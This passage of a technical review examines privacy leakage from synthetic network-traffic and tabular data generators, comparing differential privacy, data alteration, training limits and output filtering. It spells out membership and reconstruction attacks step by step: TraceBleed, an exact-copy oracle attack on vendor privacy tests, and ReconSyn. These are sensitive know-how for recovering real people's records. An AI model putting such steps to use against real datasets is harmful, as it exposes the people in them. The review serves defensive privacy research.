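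The last task was to predict the size of the next packet. For models trained on NetDiffusion's output, the typical error fell from 160 bytes without differential privacy to under 120 with it. NetShare's output gave the best predictions at ε = 4 and NetSSM's at ε = 0.1. But the median packet in this dataset was only 48 bytes, and models trained on real traffic did much better. Four of the nine errors listed for ε = 0.1 are identical to those for ε = 0.5, which may be a copying mistake.

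Chu and colleagues attribute the improvements to less overfitting. Without differential privacy, NetShare's loss was about 15% higher on unseen video traffic than on training data, and NetDiffusion's was about 32% higher. DP-SGD cut the difference to less than 5% for NetDiffusion and almost to zero for NetShare, though some overfitting returned by the end of NetShare's fine-tuning. Clipping and noise keep a model from fitting a few captures too closely, so it may learn rarer traffic better. Stopping training earlier might help in a similar way without adding noise, but Chu and colleagues didn't test this.

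### Following a source across its flows

TraceBleed, the source-level attack of Jin and colleagues, needs only the synthetic trace and some reference traffic. It works as follows:

1. Divide the reference traffic into overlapping time windows, and group the packets in each window by source and flow.
2. Train a neural network to turn each window into a vector, using only packet sizes and the times between packets. Training moves vectors from the same source closer together and those from different sources further apart.
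3. Use a later part of the reference traffic to choose a distance below which two windows count as close.
4. For each of the target's windows, find the nearest window in the synthetic trace and check whether it is close.
5. Use a statistical test to decide whether enough windows are close to conclude that the source was in the training data.

The TraceBleed attack relies on patterns of behaviour, so it doesn't need real addresses. Someone who visits the same websites every day produces a recognisable mix of flows, even if each flow is different. On real traces, the attack's F1 score was 81% higher than random guessing.

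Jin and colleagues then used TraceBleed to attack synthetic versions of five traces. They tested NetShare with ε = 7, 40 and 70 per flow, and NetDPSyn with ε = 2, 10 and 20 per packet. On average, differential privacy lowered the attack's F1 score by 25% and made fidelity 46% worse. These figures are for synthetic traces ten times as large as the originals, and smaller releases leaked less.

The results behind these averages varied widely between generators and traces. With NetDPSyn at ε = 2, the attack's F1 score was below that of guessing on all five traces. On MAWI, a trace from a Japanese internet provider, private NetShare had better fidelity and less leakage than ordinary NetShare. On CAIDA, private NetShare at ε = 7 had 29% worse fidelity than ordinary NetShare, and the attack did 4% better. That test had only 45 sources, so the 4% could be due to chance. NetDPSyn has no version without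 noise, so the averages partly compare different generators.

A synthetic trace may still reveal which sources were in the training data even when an attack's F1 score is below that of guessing. TraceBleed missed many of these sources, which lowered its score. But when it flagged a source as being in the training data, it was right about 58% of the time, compared with 38% for guessing.

### Protecting flows or protecting sources

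The private generators' guarantees cover single flows or packets, so TraceBleed's success against them doesn't contradict those guarantees. By group privacy, NetShare's ε = 7 for each flow becomes ε = 700 for a source with 100 flows, and NetDPSyn's strictest setting, ε = 2 for each packet, becomes ε = 2,000 for a source with 1,000 packets. Both values are too large to limit an attack on the source. Noise that hides the effect of one flow can still preserve patterns that appear in hundreds of flows.

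The obvious remedy is to make the source the unit of privacy. Jin and colleagues grouped the CAIDA training data by source address instead of by flow, pretrained NetShare on public traffic and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD at ε = 7. The model could then produce only flows with a single packet:

| Traffic | Longest flow (packets) | Mean length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3,444 | 4.78 | 35.60 |
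| NetShare, by flow, no DP | 778 | 3.35 | 10.42 |
| NetShare, by source, ε = 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Single-packet flows are useless for studying connections, because they contain no replies, no gaps between packets and no changes in speed.

Noise may not be the only cause of the lost fidelity. Jin and colleagues report an 81% loss when NetShare changes from learning flows to learning sources, but their chart of this loss leaves out the private model. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from making NetShare learn whole sources, even without noise. They kept all the other settings the same and tested only one trace and one privacy budget. The result shows that this version of NetShare doesn't work, but other generators might protect sources with less loss.

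NetDPSyn would need much more noise to protect whole sources than to protect single packets. Roughly, if it measured 20 tables at ε = 2 and split the budget for counts equally, each count would have noise with a standard deviation of about 12 packets. To protect sources that contribute up to 100 packets each, the noise would have to be 100 times larger, or about 1,250 packets. In a trace of a million packets, a cell with 1% of the traffic would then be off by about 12%. For a cell with 500 packets, the standard deviation of the noise would be more than twice the count.

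Even this source-level guarantee might not stop TraceBleed. An epsilon of 7 alone allows a balanced accuracy of up to 99.9%. If the noise is Gaussian, the limit is about 77% at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is still high enough for a useful attack.

### Why the two studies disagree

Chu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can protect some generators without making their output less useful. Jin and colleagues conclude that it either fails to stop attacks or severely damages fidelity. The two studies measured different things:

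| | Chu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attack | A capture of up to ten packets | Any traffic from a source |
| What the attacker has | The model's weights | A synthetic trace and reference traffic |
| Privacy budgets | ε = 0.1 to 4 | ε = 2 to 70 |
| Measures of quality | Header fields and prediction tasks | Addresses, ports, packet sizes, timing, flow lengths and traffic per source |

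The favourable verdict on privacy is based on NetSSM, which Jin and colleagues did not test. Both studies attacked private versions of NetShare, and neither found reliable protection. In the first study, this was probably because the model was trained without noise on the same captures. In the second, the guarantee applied to flows, while the attack targeted sources.

The two studies also measure quality in ways that favour different conclusions. Chu and colleagues cut every capture to ten packets, so their results can't show whether a generator can produce long flows. They also chose a prediction task that doesn't depend on timing, because synthetic traffic usually reproduces timing badly. Jin and colleagues' measurements include both long flows and timing. Tran and colleagues take a third approach, adding noise to selected header fields before training, which is not directly comparable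 with either study.

In the video traffic used by Chu and colleagues, the privacy guarantee is much weaker for a household than for a single capture. The traffic came from devices in only 15 households, so a training set of 2,500 captures contained an average of about 167 from each. The strictest budget in the study, ε = 0.1 per capture, therefore becomes about ε = 17 per household. Even if the model were trained correctly, this would offer almost no guarantee that an attacker couldn't tell whether a household took part.

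## Changing the training data or the training procedure

Developers can also reduce memorisation by altering records before training or by limiting how closely the model fits them. These methods avoid the heavy noise of DP-SGD, but they give no guarantee against untried attacks. The evidence for each method comes from tests, many of which count near-copies of training records instead of running attacks.

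### Mixing rows

TabCutMix, which Fang and colleagues designed for diffusion models, trains the generator on combinations of real rows:

1. Choose a class, such as one of the diagnoses, with a probability equal to its share of the data.
2. Choose two random rows, A and B, from that class.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Take each column from row A with probability λ, and otherwise from row B.
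5. Train the generator on the new row.

If the class is the diagnosis, mixing rows 1 and 3 of the hospital table could produce a 34-year-old man from K1A with asthma and a bill of $205.10. No such patient exists, so a model that memorised this row would not reproduce anyone's full record, though it would reproduce a real patient's exact bill. Row 5 gets no protection because the 89-year-old is the only patient in the table with nephropathy, so there is no other row to mix with hers.

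A broader class, such as whether the patient survived, would give her record others to swap values with, but it could also combine her age with a childhood disease. TabCutMixPlus makes such combinations less likely. It measures how strongly each pair of columns is related, groups the strongly related ones and swaps each group as a unit. If age and bill are in one group, the new row takes both from the same patient. The drawback is that larger pieces of real records stay intact.

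Fang and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones. Mixup averages two rows, and SMOTE creates a row between a real row and one of its near neighbours. Mixup lowered the share of memorised rows in TabDDPM's output on Adult only from 31.0% to 30.0%.

### Removing the most memorised rows

A few rows account for much of the copying. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, counted how often TabDDPM's output copied each training row, and found that it copied most rows rarely and a small number repeatedly. Their method, DynamicCut, tries to find those rows early in training:

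1. Train the generator and draw synthetic rows from it after each early pass over the data.
2. After each pass, score every real row by how closely the synthetic rows nearest to it copy it. The score uses the distance-ratio test with a range of thresholds instead of only one third.
3. For each real row, average the highest tenth of its scores.
4. Remove the 10% of rows with the highest averages.
5. Train a new generator on the remaining rows.

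The table shows the share of TabDDPM's output that counted as memorised, using the threshold of one third. The Default dataset describes credit card customers, and Shoppers describes visits to an online shop.

| Method | Default | Shoppers | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| SMOTE | 17.5% | 26.6% | 29.0% |
| TabCutMix | 16.8% | 25.6% | 27.6% |
| TabCutMixPlus | 18.0% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
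| DynamicCut | 18.7% | 29.4% | 26.8% |
| DynamicCut with TabCutMix | 15.8% | 24.2% | 26.3% |

Combining DynamicCut with TabCutMixPlus reduced memorisation by 18% on Default, 23% on Shoppers and 15% on Adult. DynamicCut alone had little effect on Default and Shoppers. On Adult, DynamicCut alone gave most of the combination's reduction, and TabCutMixPlus alone reduced memorisation slightly more than the combination.

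The next table shows how much the combination reduced quality. Each cell gives the scores before and after, out of 100.

| Measure | Default | Shoppers | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction by a model trained on the output | 76.8 → 76.7 | 92.2 → 91.5 | 91.1 → 90.8 |
| Relationships between pairs of columns | 94.5 → 89.3 | 92.9 → 89.1 | 97.8 → 96.7 |
| Coverage of the real data's variety | 44.4 → 37.9 | 52.6 → 46.2 | 51.5 → 45.8 |

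Predictive performance barely fell, but the output covered less of the variety in the real data. Part of that drop may be due to fewer copies, since a near-copy of a real row counts as covering it. SMOTE did far more damage on Default, where its score for relationships between columns fell from 94.5 to 28.6.

DynamicCut's early signals seem to identify the most copied rows much less well than counts from a fully trained model do. In a separate experiment on Adult, removing the 10% of rows that a fully trained model had copied most often cut memorisation by 38%, and removing 10% at random cut it by 16%. DynamicCut also removes 10%, and it cut memorisation by 14%. The comparison is rough because the results of random removal were erratic, with no reduction at 5% and a 12% reduction at 20%.

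Removing exposed rows may expose others. If the hospital deletes row 5, the 71-year-old with diabetes becomes the oldest patient in the table and the only one with few neighbours. In the Adult experiment, removing the most copied 20% of rows left memorisation at 19.9%, no better than the 19.4% after removing 10%. Other rows may have taken the place of the removed ones, but a smaller training set could also explain the result. A direct test would attack the same remaining rows before and after the removal.

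### Fewer near-copies and attack success

The memorisation figures do not measure how much these methods weaken an attack. In an example from the DynamicCut study, one real row in Adult describes a divorced white woman of 42 who works 42 hours a week in sales. TabDDPM generated an otherwise matching woman aged 55 who works 68 hours. With DynamicCut and TabCutMix, it generated a Black woman of 38 who works 40 hours. The second synthetic woman is closer to the real one in age and hours, but the distance formula penalises a change of category much more heavily than a change in a number.

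The distance-ratio test also favours TabCutMix. The mixed asthma patient is about equally far from rows 1 and 3, so a generator could reproduce that record exactly without raising the memorisation ratio.

Fang and colleagues also measured the share of synthetic rows that were closer to the training data than to real rows kept out of training. A generator that memorised nothing should score about 50%. Before any mitigation, TabDDPM scored 49% on Default, 51% on Shoppers and 52% on Adult. Up to 31% of its rows counted as memorised, but its output overall was hardly closer to the training data than to unseen data, so many of those rows may not be evidence of memorisation.

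The comparison with unseen rows is not reliable either. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, attacked two diffusion models, TabDiff and ClavaDDPM, under many different training settings. TabDiff's score on this comparison stayed near the ideal in nearly every test, even though the success of membership attacks changed greatly. A measure based on the distance ratio also did not reflect some of the changes in ClavaDDPM's leakage. A publisher who uses TabCutMix or DynamicCut would therefore need to run membership attacks before claiming that either method protects people.

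### Replacing rare values

A developer can keep an unusual row in the training data but change the values that make it unusual. Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, tested this approach on a generator from their company, MOSTLY AI. TabularARGN turns every column into categories and generates a row one column at a time. Before training, it replaces any category that has fewer than about five to eight records with a placeholder or a more common value. It also lowers the highest numbers in a column to roughly the fifth- to eighth-highest value, and raises the lowest ones in the same way. For example, if only three patients had nephropathy, their diagnosis would become "rare", and the highest bill, $48,213.67, would be lowered to match another patient's smaller bill.

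Sidorenko and Tiwald then attacked the records of the two most unusual people in a sample of 1,000 Adult records. Their attackers knew all the training data and trained 1,000 shadow models. The strongest attack had an AUC of 0.635 when rare values were kept and 0.501 when they were replaced. Differential privacy at ε = 1 lowered the AUC of every attack to between 0.50 and 0.52.

The attack results are encouraging, but they cover only two people, chosen because their records were unusual before the replacement. Someone else may be the most exposed afterwards. The rule also gives no differential privacy guarantee, because if a diagnosis has exactly the minimum number of patients, removing one of them removes the diagnosis from the output.

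### Shorter training, more data and smaller models

All versions of TabularARGN in that test also used early stopping and dropout. Early stopping sets aside some real rows, measures the model's error on them after each pass, and ends training when the error stops falling. Dropout switches off a random quarter of the units in part of the network at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on details of individual records.

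Early stopping is harder with diffusion models because their error on unseen rows is not a simple guide to output quality. Sidorenko and Tiwald tried it, but some of the models' output often remained too close to the training data.

Zamanlooy and colleagues measured how these choices affect attacks. They trained ClavaDDPM and TabDiff on 20,000 transactions from the Czech bank whose data was used in the MIDST competition, and on 10,000 records of diabetes patients from US hospitals. They attacked the models with the competition's winning method, and repeated the tests on ClavaDDPM with a runner-up method. They measured success by the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate.

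Attack success rose almost continuously with the number of training steps. The table shows how ClavaDDPM's output quality changed on the hospital data. The column gap is the average difference between the real and synthetic distributions of single numerical columns.

| Training steps | Column gap | Error in correlations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.193 | 2.11 | 32% |
| 25,000 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 49% |
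| 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 200,000 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 0.032 | 0.12 | 67% |

Stopping at 25,000 steps would suit someone who needs only single columns to be accurate, but the correlations between columns would be almost four times less accurate than at 200,000. Training beyond 200,000 steps hardly improved the data and made attacks more successful. In the bank table, however, which has only eight columns, the correlations were as good at 25,000 steps as at 200,000.

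Larger training sets greatly reduced attack success for both models. On the hospital data, they also improved quality, with coverage rising from 15% with 1,000 records to 71% with 20,000. But on the bank data, coverage fell from 61% with 5,000 records to 34% with 100,000. ClavaDDPM's size and number of training steps stayed the same, so it may not have been able to learn the larger dataset fully. A hospital with data on only 1,000 patients can't use this method.

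Smaller models leaked less, but their synthetic data matched the real data less closely. On the hospital data, a narrower and shallower ClavaDDPM covered 48% of the real data's variety, compared with 69% for the standard version, and its error in correlations was nearly five times as large. Batch size had no consistent effect on leakage. Larger batches generally made the winning attack more successful against ClavaDDPM and less successful against TabDiff.

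Keeping the training settings secret would not help much, because attacks often worked even when the attacker's shadow models were larger than the target model or trained for longer. For an attacker with full access to ClavaDDPM, using one shadow model instead of the usual 7 or 20 lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points.

### Generating small tables from a pretrained model

With very little data, there may be no good point at which to stop training. In *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM on 200, 400 and 600 rows of the Adult dataset. With 200 or 400 rows, the output moved closer to the training rows before it became good enough to use. These models did not show the gap that Bonnaire and colleagues found in image models, which learned to generate well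 before they started to memorise.

Their alternative, DiffICL, learns how tables behave in general from other datasets:

1. Collect more than 800 real tables and divide each one at random into context rows and query rows.
2. Train a diffusion model to generate the query rows when given the context rows. Copying the context doesn't help, because the query rows are different.
3. For a new table, give the model some of the rows as context and let it generate new ones, without training it further.
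4. The model produces vectors, so train a small network for each column on the remaining real rows to turn the vectors into values.

Han and colleagues tested DiffICL on 14 tables with between 259 and 10,535 training rows. Models trained on its output had an average prediction score of 74.0, compared with 71.4 for TabSyn, 68.1 for TabDDPM and 76.9 for real data. The score fell to 57.0 when the researchers limited pretraining to the target table, so most of the advantage came from pretraining on other tables.

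The evidence on privacy is weaker. About 62% of the rows DiffICL generated were closer to the training data than to unseen data, compared with 63% for TabDiff and 69% for TabDDPM. DiffICL's lead over TabDiff is small, and in tests by Zamanlooy and colleagues, this kind of measure did not detect large changes in TabDiff's leakage.

DiffICL still uses real rows when it generates data. Ward and colleagues used copied digits to identify all 128 real rows they had given to TabPFN-v2, another pretrained table model. DiffICL's training discourages such copying, but the networks that produce the final values learn from real patients' values. The same attack would be a good test of whether DiffICL copies those values.

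### Leakage from traffic without mitigation

Tran and colleagues ran membership, extraction and network-specific attacks on NetShare, NetDiffusion, TrafficLLM and NetSSM, using each attack only on generators whose output suited it. The five datasets contained traffic from smart-home devices, online services and simulated attacks, with 480 to 1,103 captures each. In the main tests, the attacker could only query the model, and every generator except NetDiffusion was trained for one pass over the data.

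NetSSM leaked the most. The membership attack reached an 88% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, though the non-members came from different types of traffic than the members, which may have made them easy to recognise. The attack was less successful against TrafficLLM and much less successful against NetDiffusion.

Extraction failed completely against NetDiffusion, but on four of the five datasets, at least 40% of the sequences from NetSSM and TrafficLLM contained a verbatim run of training content. Most of the matches in NetSSM's output were in the header fields that hold MAC and IP addresses. On most datasets, more than 80% of the source IP addresses NetSSM generated were real, and on some, its output included over 30% of all the source addresses in the training data.

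NetSSM also revealed who communicated with whom. Tran and colleagues compared the 100 busiest connections in the real and synthetic traffic. The overlap in MAC addresses reached 100% for both devices and connections, while the overlap in IP addresses reached 40% for devices and 35% for connections. Most of the exposed addresses had many connections. NetShare revealed very little of this structure.

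The table shows how far several header fields were from their real distributions. Smaller distances make fingerprinting easier.

| Field | NetSSM | TrafficLLM | NetDiffusion | NetShare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Packet identification number | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Type of service | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Packet size | 0.12 | not tested | 0.14 | 0.28 |

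A generator can pass one memorisation test and fail another. On USTC, one of the attack datasets, the membership attack did poorly, but many generated sequences still contained training content.

### Replacing addresses

Tran and colleagues then altered the training data and retrained NetSSM, the only generator on which they tested mitigations. They changed the addresses in three ways:

- Constant: every IP address becomes the same address, and so does every MAC address.
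- Pseudonymous: each address becomes a random one, always the same for the same original.
- Truncated: the last 8 bits of each IP address and the last 12 bits of each MAC address become zero, so 192.0.2.14 becomes 192.0.2.0.

Separate tests added noise to sensitive header fields but left the addresses unchanged. The next table shows how each change affected the results. A negative number means less leakage for membership, extraction and fingerprinting, and worse data for fidelity and accuracy. Accuracy refers to classifiers that recognise the type of device or online service.

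| Training data | Membership | Extraction | Fingerprinting | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One flow per capture** | | | | | |
| Constant | −0.38 | −0.91 | +0.11 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Pseudonymous | −0.14 | −0.91 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Truncated | −0.23 | −0.91 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Noise, ε = 1 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
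| **Several flows per capture** | | | | | |
| Constant | −0.03 | −0.43 | +0.02 | −0.15 | not tested |
| Pseudonymous | −0.18 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Truncated | +0.02 | −0.43 | +0.03 | −0.06 | not tested |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 | not tested |
| Noise, ε = 1 | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 | not tested |

All three address changes reduced extraction to zero, but this result is less impressive than it looks. Tran and colleagues don't say whether they searched for matches in the original training data or the altered version. With constant addresses, every altered packet begins with the same 12 bytes, which NetSSM could easily learn to reproduce. Extraction needs a match of only ten bytes, so a search of the altered data should have found matches almost everywhere. Finding none suggests they searched the original data.

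In that case, any ten-byte run that includes a replaced address would almost never match, even if NetSSM had memorised the altered capture perfectly. The header has 14 bytes between the MAC and IP addresses, but every ten-byte run within them includes the packet's length and identification number, which vary between packets. Zero extraction shows that long verbatim runs of the original headers no longer appeared, but not that NetSSM memorised less.

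Truncation can reduce extraction to zero while leaving most of each address in the output. It keeps the first 24 of the 32 bits in an IP address and 36 of the 48 bits in a MAC address, including the code for the device's manufacturer. Every ten-byte stretch that includes part of a MAC address also contains some of the deleted bits, so it no longer counts as a match.

Replacing addresses with pseudonyms preserves the pattern of connections. A company's main server will still have the most connections under its new address, so someone who knows how the network is organised may recognise it. TraceBleed identifies sources from packet sizes and timing, without using addresses.

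The drop in membership inference success may also be specific to the attack, which measures how well NetSSM predicts the first packet of a capture. Addresses take up 20 of the first 34 bytes of that packet, so replacing them removes much of what the attack could detect. With several flows per capture, only pseudonyms made much difference.

### Noise on header fields

Tran and colleagues added noise to eight properties that can help identify devices or software, including TTL, packet size and flow size. They split the privacy budget equally among these properties, then clipped and rounded the noisy values to keep them valid.

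The noise weakened fingerprinting, with little change in the fidelity score or accuracy. However, that score covers only addresses, ports and protocols, which received no noise. In the noisy fields, privacy improves because the values are less faithful to the real data, so an analyst who needs accurate packet sizes would be worse off.

The membership inference and extraction results barely changed because the addresses were still in the training data. For the same reason, protecting some fields with an ε of 0.1 does not give the whole record a differential privacy guarantee. Suppose only one capture contains the address 192.0.2.14. Noise may change a packet's TTL from 64 to 71, but the address goes into the training data unchanged. If the address appears in the output, the capture was almost certainly used. Under differential privacy, that output would have to be nearly as likely without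 the capture.

If the budget applies to each packet, the guarantee for a capture of 2,000 packets, the maximum in these datasets, would weaken to ε = 200 even for the noisy fields.

The amount of noise is also in doubt. A budget of 0.1 divided evenly among eight properties leaves 0.0125 for TTL. Since TTL can range from 0 to 255, hiding its value with Laplace noise would require a scale of 255 / 0.0125, or 20,400. After clipping, more than 99% of the TTL values would be 0 or 255. The average distance for the eight properties rose by only about 0.1, which suggests the actual noise was much smaller.

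## Changing or filtering what the model outputs

A publisher can also control a generator's output without changing its training. This may be the only option for an organisation that bought a trained generator or can no longer afford to retrain one. The most common control is to check for synthetic rows that are too close to real ones.

### Distance checks

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data software. All twelve used a check of this kind, and five offered no differential privacy. Almost all claimed their products complied with data protection law. Ganev worked for one of the twelve, Hazy, at the time.

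Some companies use a filter, which deletes any synthetic row that matches or nearly matches a training row. Others test the synthetic table as a whole:

1. Split the real data into two equal halves and train the generator on one of them.
2. Measure the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training row.
3. Do the same for each real row in the unused half.
4. Check that the synthetic table has no larger a share of exact copies than the unused half.
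5. Compare the 5th percentile of the two sets of distances, and check that the synthetic one is no smaller.
6. Repeat step 5 with the distance to the nearest training row divided by the distance to the second-nearest.

The unused half shows how close different people's records come by coincidence. If the synthetic rows come no closer, the table passes.

These measures can detect widespread copying. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) introduced known leaks into synthetic tables, for example by copying in a share of the real records or by overfitting the generator. Most of the privacy measures they tested rose with the size of the leak. Several of the researchers work for Aindo, another of the twelve companies.

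A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail, because a handful of people barely affect a 5th percentile. In Ganev's study, a synthetic table passed all three tests even though it contained every outlier in the training data, each with a tiny change, along with a huge number of copies of one ordinary point. Similarly, a hospital could publish row 5 with the bill changed by a cent and still pass if enough of the other rows were unremarkable. A table that copied every record in the unused half would also pass, although those records belong to real patients too.

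Deleting synthetic rows that are close to training records can itself expose those records. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 synthetic datasets from the formula behind some artificial two-column data, without training a model on the records themselves. They then removed points close to those records. When they plotted the remaining points, the outlying records showed up as holes, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese". The method doesn't work with many columns unless the attacker is looking for particular people. But if a generator often produces women in their late eighties from K7X and never one with nephropathy and a bill near $48,000, the gap suggests that the training data includes such a woman.

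### Test results as a source of leaks

Many vendors let customers edit a synthetic table, run the privacy test on it and see the scores. An attacker can use this to find out whether the 89-year-old was in the hospital data:

1. Test a synthetic table that contains no exact copies.
2. Add her record and test the table again.
3. If the share of exact copies has risen above zero, she was in the training data.

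If the publisher allows no exact copies, the result changes from pass to fail, which reveals the same thing. An attacker who doesn't know her diagnosis can try each possible one. This attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators in the study and took less than a second. Three earlier attacks, which train hundreds of shadow models, scored between 0.51 and 0.95 and took up to 124 hours.

A longer attack called ReconSyn recovers outliers without knowing anything about them beforehand:

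1. Generate a large synthetic table and find the regions with few rows.
2. Submit a row from one of these regions together with many copies of a common row whose distance to the training data is already known. The overall score then reveals the distance of the unusual row.
3. If the distance is zero, the row is an exact training record.
4. If it is small, change one column at a time and keep the changes that reduce the distance, until it reaches zero.

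ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers, depending on the dataset and generator. On the full Adult table, sampling alone found at most 5% of them for four of the five generators, and the column-by-column search raised this to between 78% and 90%. The attack even worked on a generator that picks each value at random, recovering 79% of all the training records in a small version of Adult. That version had only about 100,000 possible rows, so random guesses would match many real ones, and the test confirmed which guesses were right.

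The attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers in the small table when the generator used differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, because the test compared the output with the real data without adding noise. A publisher could add noise to the test, but every run would use up some of the privacy budget, and the generator could no longer produce unlimited data. Hiding the scores is only a partial remedy. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that an attacker who sees only a pass or fail could still reconstruct records to within 5% of the original.

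The attacks are much weaker if outsiders can't run the test repeatedly. With one synthetic table and one set of scores, the attacker recovered 8% to 17% of outliers in the small table and none in the other datasets, and most of the guesses for the small table were wrong. A hospital that tests a single file internally and keeps the scores private therefore avoids most of this risk, but the test can still miss leaks.

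### Copied digits

Distance checks miss leaks in which language models copy digits. Ward and colleagues detect these leaks with LevAtt, an edit-distance attack that compares rows as text rather than as numbers.

RealTabFormer is a good test of distance checks because its training includes one to stop the output from coming too close to real rows. Even so, LevAtt found more leakage from it than from any other fine-tuned model. LevAtt's average AUC over five tables was 0.65 for RealTabFormer, compared with 0.53 for GReaT, which also starts from GPT-2. On CASP, a table of protein measurements, LevAtt identified 35% of RealTabFormer's training records at a 10% false positive rate. LevAtt did no better than guessing against CTGAN and TVAE, which don't write rows as text.

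In tests on artificial data, LevAtt became more successful as the number of digits per row increased, up to about 100. Tables with account numbers, timestamps or exact sums of money are therefore the greatest concern.

Leakage can be more severe when a publisher puts real rows in a prompt. Over 35 datasets, LevAtt had an average AUC of 0.63 against Llama 3.3 70B and 0.97 in the 20 worst runs. Prompts with fewer rows leaked more, with an average AUC of 0.67 for 32 rows and 0.60 for 128. DP-SGD can't protect these rows because there is no training step to add noise to. A publisher would have to replace the real rows with private synthetic ones, as PriTabICL does, or change the model's output.

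### Changing digits

Ward and colleagues propose two ways of breaking up copied digits. The Digit Modifier works on a finished synthetic table:

1. Find the largest absolute value M in each numerical column.
2. Give each value x in the column a probability p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × |x| / M.
3. Change each digit of x with probability p.

With a minimum of 10% and a maximum of 30%, a copied bill of $48,213.67 that was the largest in its column would have about two of its seven digits changed. In a bill of $205.10, each digit would have about a 10% chance of changing. The method ignores place value, so it could turn $48,213.67 into $98,213.67 as easily as into $48,213.62. On an artificial table whose values were all close to 300, the method made LevAtt less successful, but the data quickly moved away from the real distribution.

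The replacement digit is random in the paper's main algorithm, but in the appendix it is always the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. An attacker who knew the appendix's rule could count a digit one higher as a match, which would undo much of the protection.

The tendency-based logit processor, or TLP, acts while the model is writing. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. TLP narrows the gaps between the top scores first:

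1. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Replace each rescaled score x with x^(1/t), where t is greater than 1.
3. Return the scores to their original range and convert them to probabilities.

Suppose the model is about to copy the first digit of the bill, and only three digits are possible. The scores are 10 for "4", 6 for "5" and 0 for "9". Rescaling changes them to 1, 0.6 and 0. The middle value then rises to 0.77 with t = 2 and to 0.95 with t = 10. The last column below shows the chance of copying all seven digits of the bill if the scores have the same pattern at each digit.

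| Setting | Chance of "4" | Chance of "5" | Chance of a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TLP | 98.2% | 1.8% | 88% |
| t = 2 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| t = 10 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 4% |

The correct digit is still the most likely one at every step, but exact copies of the whole number become rare. The replacements tend to be plausible because the model ranked them highly.

The tests used RealTabFormer on CASP and on artificial data. TLP reduced LevAtt's AUC from as high as 0.79 to 0.55, and its true positive rate at 10% false positives from 48% to below 12.5%. One measure of fidelity hardly changed, but models trained on the treated CASP output made larger prediction errors than those trained on untreated output.

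The privacy figures are less impressive than they seem because Ward and colleagues increased t until LevAtt's AUC fell below 0.55 or its true positive rate fell below 12.5%. The results therefore had to meet those limits, whatever else was leaking. They did not test either defence against other attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about TLP might find a way around it.

### Repairing risky rows

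A plain filter throws away risky rows. Li, Liu and Khalil (2026), in *PEG-Tab*, try to repair them instead, without retraining the generator:

1. Generate a row and calculate its risk score. The score rises if the row copies a training record, contains rare values or combinations, or lies closer to training records than to other real records.
2. Find the columns that contribute most to the score.
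3. Make two repaired versions of the row, changing mainly those columns.
4. Choose one of the three versions at random, with a preference for low scores.
5. Release it if its score is below a fixed limit. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the chosen version.
6. Release nothing if three rounds fail.

In step 4, the chance of choosing a version with risk score E is proportional to e^(−λE), where λ sets the strength of the preference for lower scores. If the original scores 0.9, the repairs score 0.5 and 0.4, and λ is 2, the chances are 17%, 37% and 46%.

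The repair in step 3 depends on the generator. For GReaT, PEG-Tab regenerates the row with lower scores for tokens that would produce rare values. For CTGAN and TVAE, it searches for a new network input that changes the risky columns and preserves the rest. For TabDDPM, it adds noise to the row and runs the diffusion again, keeping the safe columns near their old values.

The table gives averages over five datasets. The filtering method generated three times as many rows as needed and rejected some of them using the same risk score. Usefulness is the average of the AUC on four prediction tasks and the R² on a fifth.

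| Method | Near copies | Usefulness | Best attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7.8% | 0.561 | 0.543 |
| Filter | 5.1% | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| PEG-Tab | 2.7% | 0.585 | 0.536 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 2.3% | 0.307 | 0.531 |
| MST, ε = 8 | 2.6% | 0.630 | 0.551 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.5% | 0.213 | 0.546 |
| AIM, ε = 8 | 3.2% | 0.462 | 0.551 |

PEG-Tab removed about two-thirds of the near copies and all of the few exact ones. MST had a near-copy rate of 2.3% even at ε = 1, so most of the remaining near copies may be coincidences. The usefulness scores varied too much between datasets and generators to rank the methods, but MST at ε = 8 matched PEG-Tab on near copies and also has a formal guarantee.

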